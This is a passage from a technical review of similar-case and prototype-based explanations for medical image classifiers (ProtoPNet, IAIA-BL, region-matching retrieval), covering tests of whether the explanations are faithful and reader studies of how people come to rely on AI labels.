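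CAST checks each proposed pair by comparing 24 neighbouring positions around both patches to see whether the appearance changes in the same way in each direction. It also checks whether the layout agrees with the structure marked in the example image. With these checks and a correction for unstable features, CAST beat the best earlier method by 12.3 percentage points on a standard measure of overlap, averaged over eight datasets. Its task was to outline a structure in a new image from five marked examples rather than to make a diagnosis, but a diagnostic system would face the same problem of look-alike regions.

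Paired organs add another source of confusion. Wang (2026), in *When Position Favors the Wrong Part*, studied how software matches parts between everyday photographs, such as the left eyes of two animals. Left-right swaps made up 32% of the errors with DINOv2, a widely used general-purpose network. Wang also tested the component of DINOv2's embedding that changes when the image is mirrored. It picked the correct side 87% of the time when the part's position in the image favored that side, but only 20% of the time when position favored the wrong side.

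Chest X-rays have a fairly standard layout, so position is usually a good guide to which regions correspond. Whether a left-right mismatch matters depends on the clinical question. Pneumonia in the left lung can be a good match for pneumonia in the right lung, and a system that required the same side would discard useful cases. A mismatch is more serious when the side is part of the finding, for example when a shadow next to the heart is normal on one side and suspicious on the other.

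### Diffuse disease and 3D scans

Five pairs of matching regions suit a disease confined to one place, but not scarring or fluid throughout both lungs, where the diagnosis depends partly on how far the disease extends. Five matching patches of hazy lung could come from a patient with haze everywhere or from one with a single hazy area. Scoring more pairs would capture the extent, but the display would then either become too dense or leave out most of the pairs that produced the score.

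Designers of retrieval systems for CT and MRI scans must first choose what to match. In *Content-based 3D Image Retrieval and a ColBERT-inspired Re-ranking for Tumor Flagging*, Khun Jush, Vogler and Lenga (2025) match whole slices. Their system shortlists 20 CT scans. For each slice of the query, it finds the most similar slice in each shortlisted scan. It then adds up the similarities for each scan and ranks the scans from highest total to lowest.

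The test was whether a query scan with a tumour retrieved other scans with a tumour in the same organ. Results were measured by average precision, which is higher when relevant scans are nearer the top. With one of the three embedding models, re-ranking scored 0.807 for colon tumours and 0.942 for lung tumours, against 0.792 and 0.935 for the best method without re-ranking. It did slightly worse for tumours of the liver (0.787 against 0.811) and pancreas (0.795 against 0.802). A matched slice gives the reader less to search, but it doesn't mark where in the slice the tumour is.

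Nieto-del-Amor, Fu and colleagues (2026) avoid the matching problem in *NeuroCBIR* by dividing each brain MRI into 103 named anatomical regions. A user can search by one region, such as the hippocampus, and compare it with the same region in other brains. This works well when the anatomy is predictable, but tumours are harder because they can appear anywhere and distort the regions around them. The researchers trained the system mainly to recognise other scans of the same person, which it does almost perfectly, but that is not evidence that it finds patients with the same disease.

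### Few medical systems match regions

Few medical systems from 2025 and 2026 match free regions of a query image to regions of retrieved cases and let the reader inspect the matches. The closest is the search engine for salivary gland tumours by Roesel and colleagues. A pathologist selects a region of a slide, and the software cuts it into patches that each cover about a quarter of a millimetre of tissue. It merges patches that look nearly the same, searches the archive for similar ones, and groups the results by patient. Each earlier case then gets a score:

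$$\text{score} = F + B\,(1 - e^{-n/5})$$

*F* measures how well the earlier case covers the query. For each distinct kind of tissue in the query, the software finds the similarity of the best-matching patch from that case, then averages these similarities. *B* does the same in the other direction, starting from the *n* patches that the search returned from the earlier case. The last factor reduces the effect of chance matches. A case with one matching patch gets only 18% of *B*, while a case with 15 gets 95%. Cases that resemble the query in many places therefore score higher, which a score based on five pairs can't ensure.

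The pathologist sees a ranked list of cases with their diagnoses and can open any case to inspect the matched patches that produced its ranking, shown in their original place on the slide. The system makes no prediction, so the pathologist must draw the conclusion.

Choosing the region still takes expertise. When software rather than a pathologist chose it, the share of first results with the right diagnosis fell from 62.5% to about 54%. The score only moderately predicted whether a retrieved case had the right diagnosis (0.754, where 0.5 is guessing). All the slides came from one institution, and Roesel and colleagues have yet to test whether the tool improves pathologists' diagnoses.

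*CheXtriev* (Akash, Tadanki and Sivaswamy, 2026) retrieves chest X-rays by combining the embeddings of 18 named regions, such as the upper left lung and the heart. Its average precision across nine findings was 55.1%, compared with 49.0% for a whole-image search. Giving the network each region's identity added only about half a percentage point. To explain a result, the software covers one region of the retrieved image at a time and measures how far the image's similarity to the query falls. The resulting heatmap shows which regions of the retrieved image mattered, but not which part of the query each one resembles.

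Older pathology search engines, such as Yottixel and RetCCL, also compare sets of patches and can highlight corresponding regions. Liu and colleagues moved away from that design because the storage needed for each slide is unpredictable and the software may leave out an important region when it selects patches. Their own system reduces each slide to a single embedding, and the share of its top five results with the right diagnosis was 2 to 4 percentage points higher than that of the best patch-based engine. But their system used a newer network trained on far more pathology slides, while the older engines kept their original networks, so the comparison doesn't show whether a hospital would lose accuracy by choosing a system that shows matching regions.

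## Learned prototypes and whether the displayed match drives the prediction

A prototype-based model compares every patient's image with the same small set of learned reference patches, whereas region matching retrieves different cases for each new patient. Many medical versions build on ProtoPNet, a network that Chen, Li and colleagues designed to identify 200 bird species (*This Looks Like That*, 2018). They argue that its explanations are more trustworthy than ones added afterwards, because the network computes its prediction from the matches it displays.

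### How ProtoPNet scores an image

ProtoPNet divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and computes an embedding for each of the 49 patches, as EMD-Corr does. It also stores ten prototypes for each class. Each prototype has as many entries as a patch embedding, so the software can measure the distance between the two. For a patch embedding *z* and a prototype *p*, the similarity score is

$$s(z, p) = \log \frac{\|z - p\|^2 + 1}{\|z - p\|^2 + \varepsilon}$$

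Here ‖*z* − *p*‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of *z* and *p*, and *ε* is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The score is close to zero for a distant patch and rises steeply as the patch gets very close to the prototype.

For each prototype, the software keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, which belongs to the best match in the image. For each class, it multiplies each prototype's score by a weight and adds up the products. The softmax formula then turns the class totals into percentages.

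Training has three stages. In the first, a program adjusts the network and the prototypes together, so that each training image has at least one patch close to a prototype of its own class and none close to prototypes of other classes. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the embedding of the nearest training patch from the same class. The displayed patch then has exactly the embedding that the software uses in the comparison. The third stage adjusts the weights that connect prototypes to classes. It pushes the weights between each prototype and the classes other than its own towards zero, so that the model relies less on ruling out alternatives.

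Projection moves the prototypes, so it could change some predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only slightly and the correct class leads by a wide enough margin. On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet's accuracy was between 76% and 80%, depending on the underlying network. Compared with the ordinary version of the same network, its accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points lower to 2.9 points higher.

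### A score sheet for one mole

Suppose a ProtoPNet for moles has two prototypes per diagnosis. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own diagnosis and 0 for the other, and *ε* is 0.0001. The table shows how the model might score the mole on the patient's forearm.

| Prototype, as a reader might describe it | Diagnosis | Squared distance to the closest patch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragged border | Melanoma | 0.02 | 3.93 |
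| Blue-grey area | Melanoma | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Smooth border | Nevus | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Even brown colour | Nevus | 0.10 | 2.40 |

The melanoma scores add up to 5.03 and the nevus scores to 3.09, which softmax converts to "melanoma, 87%". The physician can see that most of the melanoma total comes from one stretch of border and that a part of the mole also matches a harmless mole fairly well.

The descriptions in the first column are the reader's own, because ProtoPNet displays only a patch, a box and a number.

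### IAIA-BL and the radiologist's marks

In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) adapted ProtoPNet to mammograms that show a breast mass. Their first attempt, which used the original design, had high validation accuracy but based its predictions on medically irrelevant parts of the image. They then made three changes.

The first was to train the model using areas marked by a radiologist. On 30 images, the radiologist marked the parts of the mass's edge, or margin, that identified its type. The training program then penalised a prototype of the correct margin type for scoring highly outside the marked area, and a prototype of any other type for scoring highly anywhere in the image. Images without these detailed marks had only an outline of the lesion, and the program penalised high scores outside that outline.

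The second change was to average each prototype's nine highest scores across the 196 patches, instead of keeping only the highest. The score then depends less on any single patch and reflects a feature that appears at several points along the margin.

The third was to split the diagnosis into two steps. The prototypes produce one total for each of three margin types: circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct (blurred) and spiculated (spiky). A short formula then computes a malignancy score from those totals alone:

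$$\text{malignancy score} = -16 \times \text{circumscribed} - 10 \times \text{indistinct} + 6 \times \text{spiculated}$$

A radiologist can check this against what they already know, since spiky margins suggest cancer and sharp ones suggest a benign mass.

On 78 test images, IAIA-BL identified the margin type about as well as an ordinary network (0.951 against 0.947, where 0.5 is guessing) and somewhat better than the original ProtoPNet (0.911). Restricting the malignancy prediction to three margin totals may have reduced its accuracy somewhat. IAIA-BL scored 0.84, an unrestricted network 0.87 and the radiologists 0.91, but with only 75 images, the difference between the two networks could easily be due to chance.

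The radiologist's marks had a clearer effect on where the matches fell. Barnett and colleagues took the 5% of pixels that each prototype highlighted most strongly and measured how many lay inside the lesion and how many lay on the part of its margin that the radiologist had marked as relevant. For IAIA-BL, 94% lay inside the lesion, but only 41% lay on the relevant part of the margin. The corresponding figures for ProtoPNet were 51% and 24%.

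### Prototypes that come with names

Huy, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning*, addressed the lack of names for prototypes by linking each one to a named finding. Their model, CSR, first learns to detect these findings, called concepts, such as an opacity or an enlarged heart. For each training image that contains a concept, CSR averages the patch embeddings, weighting each patch by how strongly it detects the concept there. It then learns a few prototypes for each concept from these averages.

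To label a new image, CSR compares each prototype with every patch of the image and keeps the highest cosine similarity. A simple final layer predicts the disease from those similarities. The reader sees the name of the concept, the matching region and a reference image. This is closer than an unnamed pair of patches to how radiologists explain a diagnosis to one another.

A doctor can also correct the model. In one example, CSR labels a chest X-ray as pulmonary oedema because of supposed fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart. The doctor draws one box around a region to ignore and another around an opacity that should count more. The doctor also rejects "enlarged heart", which sets its similarity scores to zero, and the prediction changes to tuberculosis. On three datasets, CSR beat other interpretable methods by up to 4.5% on the F1 score.

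The names of CSR's prototypes are less reliable than they look. CSR learns the prototypes from image-level labels, so an "opacity" prototype represents whatever helped the network detect opacities, which could include a drain. Huy and colleagues found some irrelevant prototypes, and they ask doctors to inspect the full set and discard any that are irrelevant before anyone uses the model. A CSR prototype also comes from a weighted average over a whole image, so it doesn't correspond exactly to the region highlighted on the reference image. ProtoPNet's projection links the prototype to the displayed region more closely.

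### Pixels outside the box

ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 by 7 grid of scores to the size of the image, then draws the smallest box that contains the highest-scoring 5% of pixels. The reader will naturally assume that the score came from inside that box.

A patch embedding also depends on pixels around the patch. A typical layer of an image network computes each new value from a 3 by 3 block of values in the layer before. After two such layers, each value depends on a 5 by 5 block of the original pixels, and layers that shrink the grid enlarge that block further. By the last layer of a deep network, a patch embedding can depend on much of the image. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of prototype models in medical imaging, warns that a displayed patch may therefore rely on context outside its box.

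In a photo of the patient's forearm, the box marking the match might surround part of a mole's ragged border while part of the score comes from a ruler beside the mole. EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr have the same weakness because their patch embeddings come from the same kind of network.

The survey describes two remedies. Djoumessi and colleagues built Proto-BagNet, a model for retinal scans that computes each patch embedding from a small, fixed area of the scan. This limits what can influence the score, though it presumably also discards context that a diagnosis sometimes needs. Gautam and colleagues kept ProtoPNet's network but changed the heatmap. They traced each similarity score back through the layers to the pixels that contributed to it, instead of enlarging the grid.

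### Close embeddings that do not look alike

Even a correctly placed box can mislead, because two patches with nearby embeddings may not look alike to a person. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed this with two experiments on bird photographs.

In the first, they took photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly and in which a prototype matched the right part of the bird, such as a head prototype matching the head. They then computed a change that would move the match elsewhere while altering each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. People could not see the change, but in one example the head prototype now matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head, and ProtoPNet still named the right species.

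Nobody would make the change in the first experiment by accident. The second experiment is more worrying for hospitals because it used ordinary JPEG compression, which shrinks image files and leaves faint traces. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs for half of the 200 species. The prototypes for those species then matched compressed test photographs well. When the researchers substituted uncompressed versions of the same photographs, the similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell. The network had partly learned to recognise compression, but the display still showed one bird part matched to another.

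Something similar could happen if one clinic supplied most of the melanomas in a training set and saved its photographs with heavier compression. The physician would see one ragged border matched to another, while part of the score depended on the compression.

Hoffmann and colleagues point out that anyone can see a head doesn't match a stomach, but an equally absurd match in a medical image may go unnoticed. They expect other kinds of noise, such as speckle in ultrasound images, to cause similar problems. Training on deliberately altered images made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate.

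### Text markers and coloured skin patches

Some shortcuts are visible in the prototypes. Nauta and colleagues applied PIP-Net, a prototype model in which several classes can share a prototype, to skin photographs and to X-rays of bones and joints. According to Le and colleagues, prototypes in this and related work have learned shortcuts such as text markers on X-rays, the edges of images and coloured patches on the skin. If most of the training photographs with a coloured patch show harmless moles, a prototype of the patch becomes useful evidence for "nevus", but it can also lead the model to misclassify a melanoma that has a patch beside it.

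Displaying prototypes helps most when a classifier has learned a shortcut. If the display shows a box around a letter on an X-ray, a person can see immediately that the match has nothing to do with disease. In PIP-Net, they can then set that prototype's weight to zero, which removes its contribution to every future prediction. An ordinary classifier has no such simple way to remove a shortcut.

This repair works only for faults that the display reveals. Nobody will be able to tell by looking at a prototype that it depends on compression traces. Switching off the text-marker prototype may also leave other prototypes whose boxes lie on bone but whose embeddings still pick up the nearby marker.

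PIP-Net doesn't always learn useful prototypes either. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which presents a different chest X-ray model, also tested PIP-Net on 668 X-rays with 14 possible labels. PIP-Net made meaningful predictions for only two of the labels. It scored 0.84 for "no finding" and 0.61 for "support devices", a category that includes tubes, where 0.5 is guessing. PIP-Net might do better with more tuning, but a hospital couldn't assume that a design that works on skin photographs will work on chest X-rays.

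### Five questions to ask of a prototype

Le and colleagues identified 486 studies of prototypes in medical imaging up to November 2026 and analysed 101 of them in detail. Only 26 of the 101 explain predictions by showing image regions (20 studies) or whole cases (6), and only four of those 26 test whether the explanations are faithful. The other 22 mostly show a few hand-picked examples or check whether the heatmaps overlap with lesions that experts marked.

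The survey proposes evaluating prototype explanations at five levels. The last column of the table applies each one to the mole.

| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Branch and prediction | If the model also uses information other than prototypes, does switching off the prototypes change the prediction? | Not needed here, because the score sheet uses only prototypes |
| 2. Region and prototype | Does the prototype's score fall when the marked region is removed? | Cover the ragged border and see whether 3.93 falls |
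| 3. Prototype and prediction | Does the prediction change when the prototype is removed? | Delete the ragged-border row, and melanoma falls from 87% to 12% |
| 4. Prototype and clinical concept | Do experts find the prototype clinically meaningful? | Ask a dermatologist whether the patch shows a ragged border or a stray hair |
| 5. Explanation and clinician | Do clinicians decide better with the explanation than with the prediction alone? | Run a reader study |

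Levels 2 and 3 are the tests of faithfulness. Gautam and colleagues tested the link between region and prototype by replacing the pixels a heatmap had marked as unimportant and checking whether the similarity score changed. The other three studies tested effects on the prediction. Wei and colleagues removed parts of brain MRI scans, starting with the most important; Djoumessi and colleagues kept only the patches most similar to the prototypes; and Nauta and colleagues added artefacts to images and switched prototypes off.

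None of the four tested both links, which is a serious gap because an explanation needs both. The ragged-border prototype could drive the prediction but respond mainly to a ruler outside its box. It could also respond to exactly the marked border but have so little weight that removing it wouldn't change the prediction.

The overlap figures for IAIA-BL belong partly to level 4. They show that the prototypes highlight the right area, but not that the highlighted pixels produced the score. Only one core study, on fetal ultrasound, compared clinicians' decisions with and without the explanations.

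Covering part of an image is also an imperfect test. Innani and colleagues warn that blanking out part of a microscope slide creates an image unlike any real tissue, which can distort the result. If the melanoma score falls when a black square covers the border, the cause may be the missing border or the unfamiliar square. Filling the gap with ordinary skin would be fairer, though the result would depend somewhat on which skin the tester chose.

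### Applying the tests to whole cases

The survey excludes systems that only search a fixed library after training, so its counts don't measure how often developers test similar-case displays. But developers can adapt most of the same tests to region matching between whole cases.

A developer could check whether EMD-Corr's marked pairs mattered for a particular patient by skipping the reordering of the shortlist and taking the vote among the original top 20. If the label stays the same, the marked pairs didn't decide it. The two methods' similar average accuracy can't be used to tell whether the pairs mattered for that patient, because the methods could be right about different images.

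Covering a marked region also tests whether that region accounts for a match. If the border of the mole does, covering it should lower the patch score and move the retrieved case down the ranking. CheXtriev does something similar by covering one region of a retrieved X-ray at a time.

Removing a prototype corresponds to removing the displayed cases from the library and repeating the vote. In the earlier example, the 20 nearest images were 12 melanomas and 8 nevi, and the screen showed five of the melanomas. When those five are removed, the next five images in the ranking replace them, and the label changes to "nevus" if at least three of the replacements are nevi. If all 20 had been melanomas, the five displayed cases would still have counted in the vote, but removing them could not have changed the label, because the other 15 would outvote the replacements.

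If a separate classifier chooses the label before any cases are retrieved, the displayed cases will always fail the removal test, however good the matches look. The covering test can still show why the search returned a case, but not why the classifier predicted melanoma. The retrieved images may have influenced the classifier during training, but a developer would have to retrain it without them to measure that influence.

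With any of these designs, experts can judge whether a matched pair shows the same finding, and reader studies can test whether the display helps.

### What computing the prediction from the matches guarantees

Supporters of prototype models reasonably reply that a saliency map approximates what a finished network does, whereas a prototype model has to use its prototypes to make a prediction. Barnett and colleagues say one advantage of IAIA-BL is that its explanations are guaranteed to match the model's reasoning. Hongbo Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Intersection of Performance, Interpretability, and Fairness in Neural Prototype Tree*, make a similar argument for a chest X-ray model that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. They say that such explanations can be more precise because they come directly from the model's decision process.

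*This looks like what?*, a review of these models by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), reports that researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable because its final layer is a simple weighted sum, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the training data.

The design guarantees that the prediction is a weighted sum of prototype scores. Anyone can add up the score sheet for the mole and get 87%, or delete a row and calculate the new prediction without running an experiment. A similar-case display added after the prediction does not allow either calculation.

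The design doesn't guarantee that the prototypes are meaningful. The sum uses the number 3.93, and the reader has to infer from a box and a pair of patches what produced it. The bird experiments, the pixels outside the box and the text markers all concern that inference. For a pure prototype model, covering the marked region is a more informative test than removing the prototype, because the score sheet already shows the effect of removal.

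A prototype network's explanation is complete only if it shows every prototype that contributed to the prediction. Nicolson and colleagues pruned their model for estimating fetal age from ultrasound scans so that four displayed prototypes accounted for about 80% of its reasoning on average. That seems a sensible compromise, but about a fifth of the reasoning is not shown. Some models combine a prototype network with an ordinary classifier, as Wang and colleagues did for mammograms. In these models, the prototypes explain only part of the prediction.

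Finally, a faithful explanation can accompany a wrong label. Some harmless moles have ragged borders. If the model labels one of them melanoma, the score sheet could accurately show that the border produced the score, but the physician would still have to decide whether a ragged border justifies a biopsy.

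## Measuring whether people accept right outputs and reject wrong ones

A reader study of case-based explanations needs at least two numbers. The acceptance rate is the share of the AI's right outputs that readers accept, and the rejection rate is the share of its wrong outputs that they reject. When readers can only accept or reject the AI's label, rejecting a right label counts as under-reliance and accepting a wrong one as over-reliance.

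Many studies combine the two rates into judgement accuracy, the share of all outputs that readers judge correctly. If *p* is the AI's accuracy, *a* the acceptance rate and *r* the rejection rate, then

$$\text{judgement accuracy} = p\,a + (1 - p)\,r$$

The result depends on *p*, so the same readers can look better or worse depending on how many wrong outputs the researchers include.

### The accuracy at which similar cases stop helping

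Suppose physicians judge a mole classifier's labels, first without similar cases and then with them. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Without cases | With cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 95% | 85% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 40% | 70% |
| Correct judgements if the AI is 80% accurate | 84% | 82% |
| Correct judgements if the AI is 60% accurate | 73% | 79% |

A classifier that is 80% accurate gives 80 right labels and 20 wrong ones for 100 moles. Without cases, the physicians accept 76 of the right labels and reject 8 of the wrong ones, which makes 84 correct judgements. With cases, they accept 68 and reject 14, which makes 82. If the classifier is 60% accurate and the physicians accept and reject labels at the same rates, there are twice as many wrong labels to catch, and they make 79 correct judgements with cases and 73 without.

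The cases cost 10 percentage points on right labels and gain 30 on wrong ones. The loss and the gain cancel out when

$$0.10\,p = 0.30\,(1 - p)$$

which gives *p* = 0.75. The cases therefore improve judgement accuracy if the classifier is less than 75% accurate and reduce it if the classifier is more accurate than that.

This calculation holds the acceptance and rejection rates fixed as the AI's accuracy changes. But physicians might accept more labels from a classifier they know to be accurate, and the few errors of an accurate classifier may be harder to spot.

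The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If accepting a wrong label did three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the break-even accuracy would rise to 90%. For moles, the harm also depends on the diagnosis, because accepting a wrong "nevus" misses a cancer while accepting a wrong "melanoma" leads to a needless biopsy. A clinical study should therefore report both rates for each diagnosis.

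### What the reader thought before seeing the label

Whether a physician accepts or rejects an AI's output doesn't show whether the AI influenced them. A physician who had already decided that a mole was a melanoma would accept the label "melanoma" without relying on it. Researchers can instead ask for a decision before showing the AI's advice, then let the physician revise it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. Twenty of them used this two-step procedure.

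*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possible outcomes when either the reader or the AI starts out wrong, but not both:

| First decision | AI's advice | Reader keeps the decision | Reader switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in the first row in which the reader keeps the right decision. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the second row in which the reader switches to the right decision.

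These two rates leave out every case in which the reader and the AI agree from the start, including those where both are wrong. Studies of case-based explanations should also count these shared mistakes, because a poorly matched case might alert the reader to one.

When the output is a number, researchers can measure how far the advice moved the reader. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, did this for estimates of a fetus's age from ultrasound images. They used an established measure called weight of advice:

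$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{first estimate} - \text{final estimate}}{\text{first estimate} - \text{AI's estimate}}$$

If a sonographer first estimates 20 weeks, the AI estimates 24 and the sonographer settles on 23, the weight of advice is (20 − 23)/(20 − 24) = 0.75. A value of 0 means the sonographer kept their first estimate, and 1 means they adopted the AI's. A negative value means they moved away from the AI's estimate, and a value above 1 means they moved past it. Nicolson and colleagues left out cases where the first estimate was less than a week from the AI's, because their model gives estimates as two-week ranges and a sonographer that close already agrees with it.

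A high weight of advice is good only if the advice was sound, so Nicolson and colleagues also check whether the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the reader's first estimate. They count moving towards the AI's estimate as appropriate reliance if it was closer, and as over-reliance if it wasn't.

This rule can count an improved estimate as over-reliance. Suppose the true age in the example is 21 weeks. The sonographer's first estimate is then off by one week and the AI's by three, so any move towards the AI's estimate counts as over-reliance, even a move to exactly 21. This happens because the rule is based on whether the sonographer had good reason to follow the AI, not on whether the final estimate improved.

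### Trust, reliance and team accuracy

Researchers usually measure trust, an attitude, with a questionnaire and reliance, a behaviour, by recording decisions. The two can differ. For example, a physician may distrust a classifier but follow it at the end of a long clinic. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may also trust a system highly because it agrees with them, whether or not it is right. Higher trust scores therefore do not show that a display improves decisions.

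A stricter test is whether the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. If a physician alone is right 78% of the time, the AI alone 80% and the two together 84%, they pass. If the physician alone is right 86% of the time, the same 84% means that the AI made the physician less accurate. In the invented example above, the physicians' 84% with the AI beats the AI's 80%, but we can't tell whether the AI helped them without knowing how accurate they would have been alone.

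Judging whether a label is correct is also easier than making a diagnosis. If the only choices are melanoma and nevus, rejecting one implies the other, but someone who correctly rejects one of 200 bird species still has 199 to choose from.

### Nearest neighbours against saliency maps, 2021

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay participants to accept or reject labels from a real image classifier. About half judged everyday photographs in 1,000 categories, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the label and the confidence score. Some groups also saw a saliency map, and one group for each type of photograph saw the three nearest training images with the predicted label. At least 30 participants saw each display, and each person answered 30 test questions.

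The test set for each type of photograph contained 300 ordinary images, half with right labels and half with wrong ones, and 150 images with tiny alterations designed to fool the classifier. The table covers the ordinary images. Grad-CAM is a common type of saliency map.

| Display | Everyday: right accepted | Everyday: wrong rejected | Dogs: right accepted | Dogs: wrong rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
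| Label and confidence only | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

On everyday photographs, people shown nearest neighbours accepted right labels and rejected wrong ones slightly more often than people shown only the label. On dogs, the neighbours made people accept more labels, both right and wrong. When the altered images were included, overall accuracy on dogs was 57.2% with neighbours and 61.7% without them, a statistically significant difference. The neighbours often showed a breed almost identical to the real one, and lay participants could not tell the two apart. A physician might have the same trouble with two diseases that look alike.

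*HIVE* (2021) tested four explanation methods, including ProtoPNet, and found that participants generally believed a prediction was correct once they had an explanation for it.

The dog results also give a real example of a break-even point. Neighbours raised acceptance of right labels by 4.4 points and lowered rejection of wrong ones by 8.7 points. If these rates stayed fixed, neighbours would help overall only when the classifier was more than about 66% accurate. In the mole example, by contrast, cases helped only below the break-even accuracy.

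Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen adjusted their results to match how often each kind of dog photograph occurs in the full dataset. Before the adjustment, on the balanced set of ordinary images, the group shown neighbours scored 56.7% and the group shown only the label scored 58.3%. After the adjustment, the group shown neighbours scored 82.9%, the highest score for any display. An automatic rule that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 50% scored 81.1%.

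The adjustment changed the mix of easy and hard images as well as the share of wrong labels. About 71% of the dog photographs were easy, meaning the classifier labelled them correctly with high confidence. People shown neighbours accepted 97% of these labels, compared with 87% for people shown only the label. The acceptance rate therefore depended heavily on the mix of images, which the simple break-even formula leaves out.

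The researchers repeated the test on everyday photographs with 11 machine-learning experts. The six who saw neighbours scored 76.7% and the five who saw Grad-CAM scored 68.0%. The groups were very small. The participants also don't represent clinicians well, because they were experts in the explanation methods rather than the subject of the images.

### Hiding the matched regions, 2022

Nguyen and colleagues (2022) tested the region-matching classifiers EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr with 709 lay participants, about 60 for each combination of display and photograph type. For each classifier, they sampled 300 right and 300 wrong outputs. Participants saw the label, the confidence score and, in five of the six groups, up to five retrieved images.

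Two of those groups saw the same retrieved images as the EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr groups, but without the boxes that marked the matching regions. Comparing these groups isolates the effect of the boxes. The table gives the results for birds. The study reports some of these rates directly, and the others follow from each group's overall accuracy and how often it accepted a label.

| Display | Right accepted | Wrong rejected | Judgement accuracy |
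|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% |
| Whole-image neighbours | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 92.9% | 35.4% | 64.1% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 84.9% | 50.3% | 67.6% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 92.7% | 38.8% | 65.7% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% |

Showing the boxes significantly improved how accurately people judged bird labels from both classifiers. People rejected about 15 more of every 100 wrong labels, but also 7 or 8 more of every 100 right ones.

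On everyday photographs, the boxes made no significant difference. Accuracy for EMD-Corr was 78.9% with boxes and 77.7% without them, and for CHM-Corr it was 77.2% with boxes and 77.6% without them. The group that saw no retrieved images did best, at 81.6%, but it judged a different classifier's outputs on different photographs, and that classifier's errors may have been easier to spot.

Before each bird question, every participant, including those in the groups without retrieved images, saw six typical photographs of the predicted species. The study therefore measured the effect of adding similar cases for people who had just seen typical ones. The 2021 experiment also began each question with sample images, three in its case.

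### Better judgement or more suspicion

The higher bird scores could mean that the boxes helped people tell right labels from wrong ones, or only that the boxes made people harder to convince. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, can separate these explanations. It assumes that each person has some sense of how well a label fits and accepts the label when that sense passes a cut-off. A stricter cut-off leads to more rejections of right and wrong labels alike. The measure *d*′ describes how well people tell the labels apart, wherever they set the cut-off:

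$$d' = z(\text{right labels accepted}) - z(\text{wrong labels accepted})$$

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For CHM-Corr, the rates in the table give a *d*′ of 1.17 both with and without boxes. For EMD-Corr, they give 1.04 with boxes and 1.09 without.

By this measure, the boxes made people more suspicious but no better at telling right labels from wrong ones. The calculation is rough because it uses group averages, and each participant's answers would give a better estimate. But the result fits a suggestion by Nguyen and colleagues that boxes on uninformative background may have made people doubt the AI. When half the labels in a test set are wrong, people who accept too many labels will score higher if anything makes them more suspicious.

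The benefit could disappear at the classifier's normal accuracy. CHM-Corr labelled 83.3% of the bird test images correctly. If the rates in the table stayed the same at that accuracy, people would judge 80.5% of labels correctly with boxes and 83.6% without them. They would be right 83.3% of the time if they accepted every label. The boxes could still be worthwhile if wrong labels did much more harm than needless rejections.

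Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how accurate the results would be if the AI's confident labels were accepted and people judged only the remaining images. For everyday photographs, this raised accuracy from 85.8% for the AI alone to 87.9%, averaged over four classifiers. For birds, the average was 86.8% either way. The researchers call the gain complementary because the combination was more accurate than both the AI alone and people judging every image. But those people saw the AI's labels, so the study doesn't show how well they would have done without AI.

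A follow-up, *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024), let users choose which patches CHM-Corr should compare. This did not always improve the accuracy of people working with the AI. *PCNN* (2023) used the same accept-or-reject task to test neighbours from several likely classes.

### Predicting what a baseball classifier will say

In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) tested whether seeing similar images helps people predict an AI's behaviour. They asked 149 online participants to predict whether a classifier would label each of 60 photographs as baseball, and showed them the classifier's answer after each prediction. In the second and third blocks of 20 photographs, one group also saw the four images that the classifier's network treated as most similar. Those images could come from either class, unlike a display that shows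 only cases with the predicted label.

In the final block, people with neighbours predicted clearly more of the 20 outputs correctly (14.3) than people without them (12.8). But the classifier was right on 14 photographs in every block, so the group with neighbours scored only 0.3 higher than someone would have by recognising baseball and assuming that the classifier was always right. The neighbours helped most when their classes matched the classifier's output, and they misled people when few of their classes matched it.

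The neighbours also made people less accurate in their own judgements of whether each photograph showed baseball. The group without neighbours was right about 98% of the time. The other group was right 98.9% of the time before it saw any neighbours, then 92.4% and 93.4% in the two blocks that included them. On one photograph, 56% of the group shown neighbours answered correctly, compared with 99% of the group without them.

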